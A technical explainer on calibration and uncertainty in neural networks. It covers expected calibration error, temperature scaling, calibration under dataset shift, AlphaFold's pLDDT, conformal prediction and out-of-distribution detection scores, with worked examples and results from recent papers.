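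## Checking whether stated confidence matches the error rate

If a gun detector's 90% confidence were accurate, one in ten alerts at that level would still be false. A single false alarm at 90%, like the one the Maryland students allege, therefore does not show that the detector overstates its confidence. Checking the figure requires many predictions with known answers.

### Expected calibration error

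Let Ŷ be the class that a network predicts, Y the true class and P̂ the network's confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1.

Of all the predictions with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80% must be right. No test set contains enough predictions at exactly 0.8 to check this, so researchers sort the n predictions into bins B₁ to B_M by confidence. In each bin they compare the share of right answers, acc(Bₘ), with the average confidence, conf(Bₘ). The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions |Bₘ| in each bin:

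ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

Here is the calculation for 1,000 predictions in three bins.

| Predictions | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.065. This network is overconfident in every bin, but an underconfident one with gaps of the same size would have the same ECE. The top bin contains 60 confident errors. Even a perfectly calibrated network would make some, because at a confidence of 0.95 it would get 30 of 600 predictions wrong.

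### What a low ECE can hide

Gaps between confidence and accuracy can cancel within a bin. Suppose the top bin holds 600 predictions: 300 with a confidence of 0.91, all of them right, and 300 with a confidence of 0.99, 270 of them right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. But at a confidence of 0.99, the network is wrong ten times as often as it should be. Putting the two groups in separate bins would show a gap of 0.09 in each.

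Narrow bins also distort the measurement, because they hold fewer predictions and chance has a larger effect. If a perfectly calibrated network makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.03 between confidence and measured accuracy. With ten predictions, the average gap is about 0.10. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the number of bins determined whether the more accurate networks in one family looked better or worse calibrated than the others.

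Averaging over different kinds of image hides errors even with unlimited data. Suppose a network gives a confidence of 0.9 to a set of images, of which 80% show dogs and 20% show foxes. If it is right about every dog and half of the foxes, its accuracy on the set is 90%, which matches its stated confidence, but someone who photographs only foxes will find that half of its answers at that confidence are wrong.

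A network can also be perfectly calibrated even though its confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. If 70% of the photographs show dogs, a network that answers "dog" with 70% confidence every time has an ECE of zero. But because its confidence never varies, its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones is 0.5, the same as guessing.

This program has an ECE of zero but a poor Brier score. For each image, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With two classes, dog and fox, the program averages 0.42. A classifier that is 95% confident and right 95% of the time also has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is only 0.095. Because the Brier score mixes accuracy with calibration, researchers usually report it beside the ECE.

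### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for a badly calibrated classifier is to divide all its logits by one constant T, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(zₙ / T)).

With two classes and a logit gap of 4, the confidence is 0.982. A temperature of 2 halves the gap and lowers the confidence to 0.881. A temperature below 1 raises confidence, which suits a network whose confidence is too low. Researchers choose the temperature by finding the value that gives the lowest average cross-entropy loss on labelled images the network did not train on, a search that takes a fraction of a second.

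Dividing the scores by a positive constant leaves the classes in the same order, so the network makes the same errors as before. Temperature scaling also cannot pick out individual mistakes. If the network labels one image with a gap of 4 correctly and another with the same gap incorrectly, its confidence in both labels drops from 0.982 to 0.881.

### How the findings changed from 2017 to 2021

Guo and colleagues found that the accurate networks of their time were much worse calibrated than older, simpler ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an older five-layer network had an ECE of 0.049, while a 110-layer ResNet had 0.165. Temperature scaling cut the ResNet's ECE to 0.013. A more flexible correction, which mixed the logits of all 100 classes, raised the original 0.165 to 0.255 because it had so many parameters that it overfitted the held-out images.

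The ResNet experiments also showed overconfidence developing during training. Late in training, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the average penalty on the same images rose. The network was classifying more images correctly but assigning too much confidence to its remaining errors. ECE rose with depth and width, and fell when training penalised large weights more strongly. This pattern is consistent with training favouring ever larger logits, though Guo and colleagues do not claim that these factors cause miscalibration.

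The tests above all used images from the same source as the training data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, to test images at five strengths. They fitted the temperature on undistorted images, as a user would have to when the distortions aren't known in advance. The table gives the ECE across the distorted test sets.

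| Distorted test sets | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, temperature-scaled | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, temperature-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.102 | 0.072 |
| Upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.164 | 0.129 |

Temperature scaling still helped, but afterward a quarter of the distorted CIFAR-10 sets had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.18 or more. Averaging the predictions of several networks worked better on strongly distorted images.

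By 2021, higher accuracy was no longer associated with worse calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that two non-convolutional designs, vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. Their calibration also worsened more slowly as image distortions grew stronger. Training data did not explain the difference, since one ResNet's ECE after temperature scaling stayed at about 0.0185 when the researchers increased its pretraining set from 1.3 million to 300 million images. They suspect that architecture is responsible, although network families also differ in how developers train them.

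Minderer and colleagues also asked which network to choose if one is more accurate and the other is better calibrated. They compared two networks that differed by 8 percentage points in accuracy and 0.009 in ECE, and assumed that a user could set aside the least confident answers for a fixed penalty. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty unless the user set aside more than 70% of the images.

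### Newer classifiers can be underconfident

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.094, mostly because its confidence was too low. An older vision transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling lowered ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the older model's to 0.021.

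The newer networks' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 on a new set of ImageNet-style photographs, while the older networks' ECE rose. ECE can fall this way even if a network's confidence stays the same. Accuracy drops on unfamiliar images, and if confidence was too low to begin with, the drop brings accuracy closer to confidence.

Correcting a network's underconfidence removes its protection against overconfidence on distorted images. Temperature scaling raised EVA's expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two strongest levels of distortion. An underconfident network needs a temperature below 1, which raises its confidence on every image, including the distorted ones it gets wrong.

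Results on ImageNet may be a poor guide to calibration on other tasks. Hekler and colleagues retrained several of the networks on four kinds of medical image. Convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers on all four. Calibration again worsened as accuracy fell on distorted photographs of skin lesions. The researchers conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from training on huge numbers of similar pictures rather than from the networks' designs.

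### Changes in cameras, places and classes

A classifier in use is more likely to receive images from a new scanner or a different population than images with the artificial blur or noise that is convenient for testing. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with these more realistic changes, including mammograms from other scanners and tissue samples with other stains. Models that started from a large pretrained network were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch.

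For single models, the most effective repair was to add a few unrelated images, such as pictures of textures, to the data used to fit the correction. These images have no right answer, so they presumably push the correction towards lower confidence. That would also explain the researchers' finding that improving calibration on changed images often worsened it on familiar ones.

A change in how common a class is can ruin calibration even if every image looks the same as before. Suppose half the test frames for a gun detector contain a gun, and a score of 0.9 is accurate there. Frames with guns must then get that score nine times as often as frames without. If only one frame in 10,000 contains a gun, the chance that an alert at 0.9 is right becomes

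(9 × 0.0001) / (9 × 0.0001 + 0.9999) ≈ 0.0009,

or less than one in a thousand. A detector maker who wanted the 90% to mean something in a school would have to check it at the rate at which guns appear in schools.

Models such as CLIP can compare an image with any list of class names, but adapting them to a task can make them less accurate and less well calibrated on new classes. Developers often adapt CLIP by "prompt tuning", which trains a few extra tokens that go before each class name. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) tuned CLIP on some classes from each of 11 datasets and tested it on others. On the other classes, CLIP had an ECE of 0.044 and an accuracy of 74.3% without tuning, compared with 0.125 and 68.3% after tuning with a common method called CoOp.

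Tuning made CLIP underconfident on the classes it was tuned on and overconfident on new ones, and no single temperature can correct both. On new classes, temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of one tuning method, CoOp, to 0.095 but raised that of another, MaPLe, from 0.058 to 0.073. Sharifdeen and colleagues instead added training penalties that keep the gaps between logits even and the class descriptions as spread out as they were in the original CLIP. These penalties lowered the ECE on new classes to 0.048 for CoOp and 0.042 for MaPLe.

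### Satellite images under cloud

The largest failures among the recent measurements come from *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, August 2026), which tested 16 encoders on satellite and aerial images. Encoders are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Some of the 16 had been trained on satellite or aerial images and others on ordinary photographs. The researchers kept each encoder fixed, trained a small classifier on its output, and then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five strengths. The table gives the average ECE on four classification datasets, with cloud at the third strength.

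| Images | Encoders trained on satellite or aerial images | Encoders trained on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Cloudy | 0.400 | 0.241 |
| Cloudy, after temperature scaling | 0.403 | 0.251 |

Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% on these cloudy ones. Some of that loss was unavoidable because the cloud covered the ground. A useful classifier would have lowered its confidence to match, but almost all of those tested became heavily overconfident. Temperature scaling did not help because Lehmann and colleagues fitted it, as is usual, on clear images, where the classifiers' confidence needed almost no correction.

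The encoders' calibration ranking on clear images also barely predicted their ranking under cloud. The rank correlation between the two was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

Users often send a model's least confident answers to a person for review. On clear images, setting aside the least confident 10% raised accuracy on the rest. This gain shrank to about zero as the distortions grew stronger, and for a few encoders, setting those answers aside slightly lowered accuracy. Replacing the small classifier with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, roughly halved the expected calibration error (ECE) under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

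These results apply to fixed encoders with a small classifier on top, since Lehmann and colleagues did not retrain whole networks. Their clouds were also synthetic. They reviewed 152 papers on models for satellite images and found none that reported a measure of calibration, so few developers seem to have looked for the problem.

### Is AlphaFold's pLDDT calibrated?

pLDDT needs a different test, because it is an estimate of a score and not a probability of being right. It is calibrated if residues with a pLDDT of 80 have an average lDDT of 80 against the experimental structure. By this standard AlphaFold 2 does well on proteins like those in its training data, with little overall bias. Squaring the 0.76 correlation between predicted and actual scores gives 0.58, so pLDDT accounts for a little over half of the variation in accuracy. A newer predictor, *SimpleFold* (2025), has a similar correlation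 of 0.77.

Biologists usually want to know how far an atom might be from its predicted position, which lDDT does not give directly. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues laid predictions over deposited crystal structures and measured the distance between matching carbon atoms, one per residue. For comparison, they did the same with pairs of crystal structures that showed the same protein in different crystal forms.

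| Residues | Median distance | Share more than 2 Å away |
|---|---|---|
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| pLDDT 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| pLDDT 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Matching crystal structures | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Residues in higher pLDDT bands were misplaced less often, so the score is informative. But one in ten residues in the highest band, above 90, was more than 2 Å out, far enough to mislead someone fitting a drug into a binding site. That band contained 86% of the residues in this sample. Multiplying each band's share of residues by its error rate shows that it also contained about two-thirds of the badly placed ones. Removing residues below the usual cutoff of 70 would have eliminated only about an eighth of the badly placed residues.

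Not all of these errors count against pLDDT. The comparison superimposes whole chains, so if a domain (a part of the protein that folds as a unit) has the right internal structure but is in the wrong place, all its residues are far from where they should be. When Terwilliger and colleagues smoothly bent the predictions to remove large-scale differences, the median error per structure dropped from 1.0 to 0.4 Å, the same as for matching crystals treated the same way. The sample had few residues with a pLDDT below 80, so the figures for the lower bands are less certain.

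Bending the backbone cannot explain errors in the side chains, which often do the chemical work. Terwilliger and colleagues moved each predicted side chain onto the experimental backbone and compared it with an electron density map from the X-ray data. They built the maps without using the deposited structures, so that errors in those structures could not make AlphaFold's predictions look wrong. Among residues with a pLDDT of 70 or more, 20% of side chains were arranged differently from the deposited structure, and 7% clearly conflicted with the data. For matching crystal structures, the figures were 6% and 2%. Residues that the original publications singled out for discussion clearly conflicted with the data at the same 7% rate (53 of 733).

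### What pLDDT leaves out

AlphaFold 2's pLDDT rates confidence in the distances between nearby residues of one protein. The model's input doesn't include ligands or ions, and they don't enter the score. A binding site can therefore have a pLDDT of 95 whether or not anything binds there, and whether the predicted shape is the empty or the occupied one. The input also lacks partner proteins when a user predicts a single chain. In one of the crystals that Terwilliger and colleagues examined, two copies of a protein swap domains, but AlphaFold 2 predicted a single compact chain.

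The position of one domain relative to another hardly affects the score either. Suppose a hinge joins two domains and the prediction turns one of them 30° too far. An atom 40 Å from the hinge ends up about 21 Å from its true position, but nearly all its neighbours move with it, so its lDDT barely changes. Measured distances in regions with a pLDDT above 70 showed a milder form of this effect, with a typical error of 0.1 Å for residues 4 to 8 Å apart and 0.7 Å for residues about 50 Å apart.

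Co-folding models do report scores for interfaces, but combining them with pLDDT can conceal a poor one. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) gives the formula that Boltz-2 uses to rank its structures, with pLDDT on a scale from 0 to 1:

confidence = 0.8 × pLDDT + 0.2 × ipTM.

A complex with a pLDDT of 0.90 and an ipTM of 0.30 gets the same combined score, 0.78, as one with a pLDDT of 0.80 and an ipTM of 0.70, although the second complex's interface is much more likely to be correct.

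A high interface score is also poor evidence that two molecules bind strongly, because it rates their predicted position on the assumption that they are together. *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Computational Models for Antibody–Antigen Binding Affinity* (2025) compared ipTM with measured binding strength for antibody variants. The average rank correlation was −0.02 for AlphaFold 3 and 0.13 for Boltz-2, so choosing the variants with the highest ipTM would have been little better than choosing at random.

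Good calibration on ordinary proteins does not carry over to unusual ones. AlphaFold 2 often gave wrong structures of fold-switching proteins higher confidence than correct ones, and scrambled repeats received a pLDDT above 90. Proteins like these are too rare in the Protein Data Bank to affect an average over thousands of chains.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction leaves the confidence score as it is and replaces the single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any trained network, however badly calibrated, and needs only some new examples with known answers.

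For a classifier, the steps are as follows.

1. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, here 0.1.
2. Take n labelled images that the network did not train on. Give each a score s = 1 − p, where p is the softmax value of its correct class. A high score means that the network gave the right answer little weight.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one at position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This score is the threshold q.
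4. For a new image, return every class with a softmax value of at least 1 − q.

With 999 calibration images, k is 900. If the 900th score is 0.85, the set includes every class with a softmax value of at least 0.15. A photograph with 93% for "dog", 5% for "fox" and 2% for "cat" gets the set {dog}. One with 70%, 25% and 5% for the same classes gets {dog, fox}. An overconfident network tends to give some correct classes very low values, which raises q and makes the sets larger.

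The guarantee is

P(the set contains the true class) ≥ 1 − α.

To prove this, we rank the new image's score, calculated with its true class, among the n calibration scores. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. The set includes the true class whenever the score falls in the first k places, which happens with probability at least k / (n + 1), and this is at least 1 − α. This probability is an average over random draws of both the calibration images and the new image. With 999 calibration images, the coverage that a particular user gets typically differs from 90% by about one percentage point.

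The 90% is again an average. If nine in ten images show dogs and the rest show foxes, the sets could contain the right answer for 94% of dogs and only 54% of foxes. A user can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for each class, if there are enough labelled images of foxes. People are most likely to act on sets that contain a single class, and these may also be wrong more than 10% of the time.

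When conditions change, the guarantee fails because the new score is no longer equally likely to take any place among the calibration scores. A threshold set on clear satellite images would be too strict for the cloudy ones that Lehmann and colleagues tested, because cloud makes high scores much more common. The sets would miss the right class far more often than promised, and users could not tell this from the output. Recalibrating on a few hundred labelled cloudy images would restore the guarantee for that kind of cloud. Recalibration cannot help a classifier that only has classes for dogs, foxes and cats when it is given a picture of a kettle, because every set it could output would be wrong.

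The same method can put error bounds on a protein structure. In the sample of Terwilliger and colleagues, about 90% of residues with a pLDDT above 90 were within 2 Å of the deposited position, so 2 Å would be roughly the 90% bound for such a residue drawn at random from similar crystals. The bound would not hold for each protein separately, because one misplaced domain can put hundreds of residues outside it. A guarantee for whole proteins would require one score per protein, such as the error that 90% of its residues stay within, and a calibration set of many proteins. Even then, a bound from crystallised natural proteins would not cover a scrambled repeat that nobody has made.

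## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A classifier of dogs, foxes and cats should reject a photograph of a kettle. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Most OOD detectors use quantities that the trained classifier already computes, so they work without retraining the classifier or changing the labels it predicts.

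### New classes and new conditions

An image can differ from the training data because it shows a class the classifier does not have, such as a kettle, or because it shows a familiar class in new conditions, such as a dog in thick fog. The dog still has a correct label, which a good classifier should find, so a detector that flags both images would throw away some correct answers. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that users often want a network to handle scans from a new hospital rather than reject them. They add that designers deliberately build networks whose output changes little under such conditions, so that output is a poor signal that conditions have changed.

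New classes also differ in how close they are to the known ones. For the dog, fox and cat classifier, a wolf is much closer than a kettle. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark that compares nearly 40 detection methods on ImageNet, sorts whole datasets into a near group and a far group. For ImageNet classifiers, the near group contains SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far group contains photographs of plants, close-ups of textures and a varied set of web images. The benchmark also has a "full-spectrum" setting, which adds images of familiar classes in new conditions and tests whether a method can accept them while still rejecting new classes.

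The same images can be close to one classifier's training data and far from another's. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) measured the distances between datasets with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Images of house numbers were a moderate distance from the CIFAR photographs but far from those in Tiny ImageNet.

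### Three scores

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the classifier's ordinary confidence:

MSP(x) = max(p₁, …, pₙ).

The detector flags an image if its highest softmax probability is too low. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so an image that matches every class badly can still pass if one logit is well above the others.

The energy score keeps that level. It also uses only the logits z₁ to zₙ:

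E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

Adding 4 to every logit leaves the softmax values unchanged but lowers the energy by 4. The detector flags images whose energy is too high, which means no class has a large logit.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the features, the list of numbers h(x) that the network computes just before its final layer. From the training images, one calculates the average feature list μₖ for each class k and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary and move together within classes. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured in units of that variation:

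D(x) = minₖ (h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ).

If the features are uncorrelated, the detector computes the distance by squaring each difference, dividing the square by that feature's variance and adding up the results. A difference of 4 counts as 16 if the variance is 1, but as 4 if the variance is 4. The detector flags images whose distance is too large.

A hypothetical network with two features and two classes, dog and fox, is enough to compare the scores. Its final layer uses the first feature as the "dog" logit and the second as the "fox" logit. The features average (4, 1) for dogs and (1, 4) for foxes, and each varies independently with a variance of 1. Thresholds of 0.67 for the softmax value, −2.6 for the energy and 6 for the distance would each accept about 95% of dogs and foxes. Bold marks the images that each score flags.

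| Photograph | Features | Maximum softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | (4.5, 1) | 0.97 | −4.5 | 0.25 |
| Dog that looks like a fox | (3, 2.4) | **0.65** | −3.4 | 3.0 |
| Kettle | (0.5, −3) | 0.97 | **−0.5** | **28** |
| Striped cloth | (9, 2) | 0.999 | −9.0 | **26** |
| Wolf | (4.2, 0.9) | 0.96 | −4.2 | 0.05 |

The softmax score rejects a real dog and accepts the kettle. The energy score corrects both mistakes but accepts the striped cloth, which produces a very large "dog" logit. The Mahalanobis distance rejects the cloth because no dog in the training data had such extreme features. All three scores accept the wolf, whose features are almost the same as an average dog's.

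Real networks fail in the same ways. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a low maximum softmax value is reasonable even for familiar photographs. Li and colleagues found that scores based on logits separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The scores also did little better than chance at detecting close-ups of stripes, because these unfamiliar images got such high confidence.

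Energy depends heavily on the network's training, because training determines the size of the logits. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, tested two public ResNet-50 networks that differ only in their training recipe. Energy had an average AUROC of 0.836 on one and 0.525 on the other, which is barely better than guessing.

The Mahalanobis distance was at first unreliable on ImageNet. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, later work largely solved this by scaling every feature list to the same length before measuring distances. The distance can still fail if the features of known and unknown objects overlap, as with the wolf.

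### Results for near and far cases

Lee and Kang ran eleven detectors on the OpenOOD datasets with eleven public ImageNet networks and six designs they trained on CIFAR-100. One of the detectors, their own VarRatio, compares the distance to the nearest class with how much the distances to all the classes vary, and it has no adjustable constant. The table gives the AUROC and, in brackets, the share of unfamiliar images the detector misses when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones.

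| Score | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.772 (73%) | 0.852 (54%) | 0.781 (79%) | 0.750 (84%) |
| Energy | 0.718 (73%) | 0.785 (57%) | 0.785 (78%) | 0.770 (82%) |
| Mahalanobis, scaled features | 0.799 (64%) | 0.923 (34%) | 0.754 (82%) | 0.812 (69%) |
| VarRatio | 0.820 (60%) | 0.938 (29%) | 0.765 (81%) | 0.828 (69%) |

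Researchers call the figure in brackets the false positive rate, or FPR@95, because they count familiar images as the positive class. For a user, it is the share of unfamiliar images that go undetected. The threshold is set so that 5% of familiar images are flagged by mistake, which can make most flags wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs show new classes close to the known ones. The maximum softmax score would flag about 27 of the 100, along with 495 of the 9,900 familiar photographs, so only one flag in 19 would be right. With VarRatio and new classes far from the known ones, about one flag in eight would be right.

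The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. On one ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis distance with scaled features missed 6% of the textures but 90% of the images in SSB-hard. Far datasets are also not always easier than near ones. On CIFAR-100, the maximum softmax score did worse on the far datasets, which include handwritten digits and house numbers. A user also can't tell which column applies to a photograph without knowing what it shows.

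The best score depends on the network, the images and the task. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that, on convolutional networks, scores based on the margins between classes worked best for images close to the training data, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images grew less similar to it. Other kinds of score did best on vision transformers. Simple softmax scores were best at the separate task of spotting familiar images that the classifier had mislabelled.

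### The case that these scores measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas cannot fix these detectors. A user wants to know whether an image belongs to any known class, but the maximum softmax value measures uncertainty about which known class to choose, and the Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the image's features are. These measures can fail to answer the user's question because training rewards a network only for features that separate its classes from one another.

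Their clearest example is a ResNet-18 trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy. A network can do this by detecting fur or ears, without learning anything that separates cats from dogs. When the researchers showed it dogs, the features it computed for them almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three known classes with an AUROC of 0.537. In a similar test, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled clear photographs of dogs as trucks, with the same confidence as for real trucks.

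Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem lies in the features themselves. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on features that four ImageNet networks produced from both familiar and unfamiliar images. This gave the oracle information that no user would have, but when tested on new images from the same datasets, it still could not separate the two groups cleanly on the harder datasets. Li and colleagues treat this shortfall as a limit on every method that uses these features. That is too strong, because the oracle could only draw a flat boundary and a curved one might do better.

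The Mahalanobis distance also fell short of the oracle because only a few directions in the feature space distinguish a given kind of unfamiliar image, and the others add noise to the distance. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required access to the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for one dataset made detection worse on others.

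A popular way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to average over many plausible versions of a network. This measures uncertainty about the network's weights, which shrinks as training data grow, so in one experiment more training data made detection worse. Another popular method, training a network to give low-confidence predictions on a set of outliers, improved the detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on familiar classes in new conditions by more than 10%.

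Nor is it enough to model the training images directly and flag the improbable ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image x is unfamiliar are proportional to

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar),

and a model of the training data supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed. A model that had learned this perfectly would rate every dog as far more suspicious than any cat, although both are familiar.

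### The case for using them anyway

A detector can be useful without measuring novelty exactly. A network trained on three classes may need only a few features, but one that separates 1,000 classes has to learn many more, and some of these will also distinguish new objects. On a strong ImageNet network, VarRatio missed only 1% of the plant photographs in the far group. The scores also take almost no computation. If a detector flags a familiar photograph because it shows two objects, the user loses a little time checking an image that the classifier might well have got wrong.

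Larger networks and broader training data also help, as Li and colleagues accept and their measurements support. At the usual threshold, the maximum softmax score missed 83% of new-class images in the near set ImageNet-OOD with a ResNet-18, and 56% with a very large vision transformer trained on web images. Detection may improve in such comparisons partly because the networks have already seen the test classes. ImageNet-OOD comes from the larger ImageNet-21k, and detection improved sharply in networks trained on that collection.

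Users may also be able to choose a suitable score without any unfamiliar images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier took eight measurements of how tightly and evenly a network's training features cluster by class, and used them to predict which scores would work well. They fitted the predictor on one network design and tested it on another. The best score on the predictor's shortlist came closer to the best available score than any single fixed choice did, cutting the average shortfall by 55% to 80%. A user would still have to pick from the shortlist, though, and these figures apply only if they pick the best score on it.

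This defence is convincing for far cases and large networks, but much weaker for near cases, where even the best average in the table leaves 60% of unfamiliar images undetected.

### When the detector learns the dataset

If only a few directions in feature space reveal unfamiliar images, developers can try to learn them from examples. They train a detector to separate photographs of new classes from photographs of familiar ones, then test it on other photographs from the same collection. Lee and Kang show that this test can be badly misleading, because the detector may have learned to recognise the collection rather than unfamiliar images in general.

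They fitted each detector in two ways. In the usual test, they trained it on half of an unfamiliar dataset and scored it on the other half. In the stricter test, they trained it on the benchmark's other unfamiliar datasets instead and scored it on the same images as before. The table gives the average AUROC.

| What the researchers fitted | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
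|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| One constant | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| Linear fit on 13 summary numbers | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Linear fit on all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, the linear fit on all features seemed almost perfect in the usual test but did worse on a new dataset. It still outperformed VarRatio there, but on CIFAR-100 it did worse than a method with no fitting. The drop in performance is larger at a working threshold. On ImageNet, the detector missed 5% of unfamiliar images in the usual test and 35% on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, the miss rate rose from 26% to 80%.

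The single constant sets how much weight a detector gives to the variation in an image's distances to the classes, relative to its distance to the nearest class. Developers usually choose it using a dataset reserved for this in OpenOOD, and the detector performed no worse on new datasets. One number can hold little information about a particular dataset, but choosing the constant separately for each test dataset still inflated the results, by 0.005 on ImageNet and 0.015 on CIFAR-100.

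Here the detector, rather than the classifier, overfits to accidental features. Every collection of images has patterns of subject and style that are unrelated to whether the images are unfamiliar. A detector fitted on close-ups of textures could learn to flag anything that resembles the ImageNet class "honeycomb". That rule would work on the other half of the textures, because both halves contain such images, but it would fail on photographs of unknown animals. The chest X-ray networks that recognised hospitals passed their internal tests for the same reason.

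Lee and Kang tested this explanation using the distances from each image to all the known classes. They fitted one detector on the distances in a fixed class order, which shows which class an image is close to, and another on the same distances sorted from smallest to largest, which hides that information. On ImageNet, the usual test overstated the AUROC by 0.083 with the fixed order and by 0.031 with the sorted distances. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.168 and 0.068. The number of adjustable values mattered less. With the same 13 inputs, going from 13 to about 540,000 raised the overstatement only from 0.019 to 0.036.

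For a linear detector, the loss has a simple geometric form. Let Δ be the displacement from the average familiar image to the average image of the test dataset, in feature space and in units of the features' variation. Let θ be the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the datasets used for fitting. The separation between familiar and unfamiliar scores, in standard deviations, then falls by

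‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ).

If all unfamiliar datasets lay in the same direction, cos θ would be 1 and a detector would lose none of its separation on a new dataset. The average cosine was 0.42 for inputs that reveal which class an image is near, which predicts a 58% loss, and 0.91 for inputs that hide this, which predicts a 9% loss. The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses.

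Fitting on more varied collections reduced the problem, and the losses were still shrinking when the researchers ran out of datasets. The oracle that Li and colleagues used was trained and tested on images from the same collections, so its score may also reflect some recognition of the collection. If so, the features contain even less information about novelty than that score suggested.

### Testing single objects

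An object detector has to test each box it draws separately for unfamiliar objects. Lee and colleagues point out that Mahalanobis distances change with the size of the box and with whether the edge of the image cuts it off, even when the object is familiar. A single threshold therefore rejects too many familiar objects in some kinds of box and misses unfamiliar ones in others.

Their method, PLUM, compares each box only with boxes of similar size that also touch, or also do not touch, the edge of the image. It gives every box a score S that is higher for familiar objects. It then ranks that score among the scores r₁ to rₙ of n reference boxes from the same group, which come from the training images:

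u = (1 + number of rᵢ ≤ S) / (n + 1).

With 999 reference boxes, a box that scores above only one of them gets u = 2/1,000 = 0.002. The method flags boxes with u below a set level, such as 0.05. This is conformal prediction applied separately to each group, and a level of 0.05 limits false alarms to 5% in every group if the reference boxes are comparable to the new ones. The giraffe that a detector had labelled "horse" with a confidence of 0.96 got u = 0.002, while a real horse got 0.92.

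The table compares a single threshold with PLUM on detectors trained on everyday photographs (PASCAL-VOC) and on road scenes (BDD100K). The unfamiliar objects came from two other collections.

| | Everyday, single threshold | Everyday, PLUM | Road, single threshold | Road, PLUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.742 | 0.930 | 0.944 | 0.963 |
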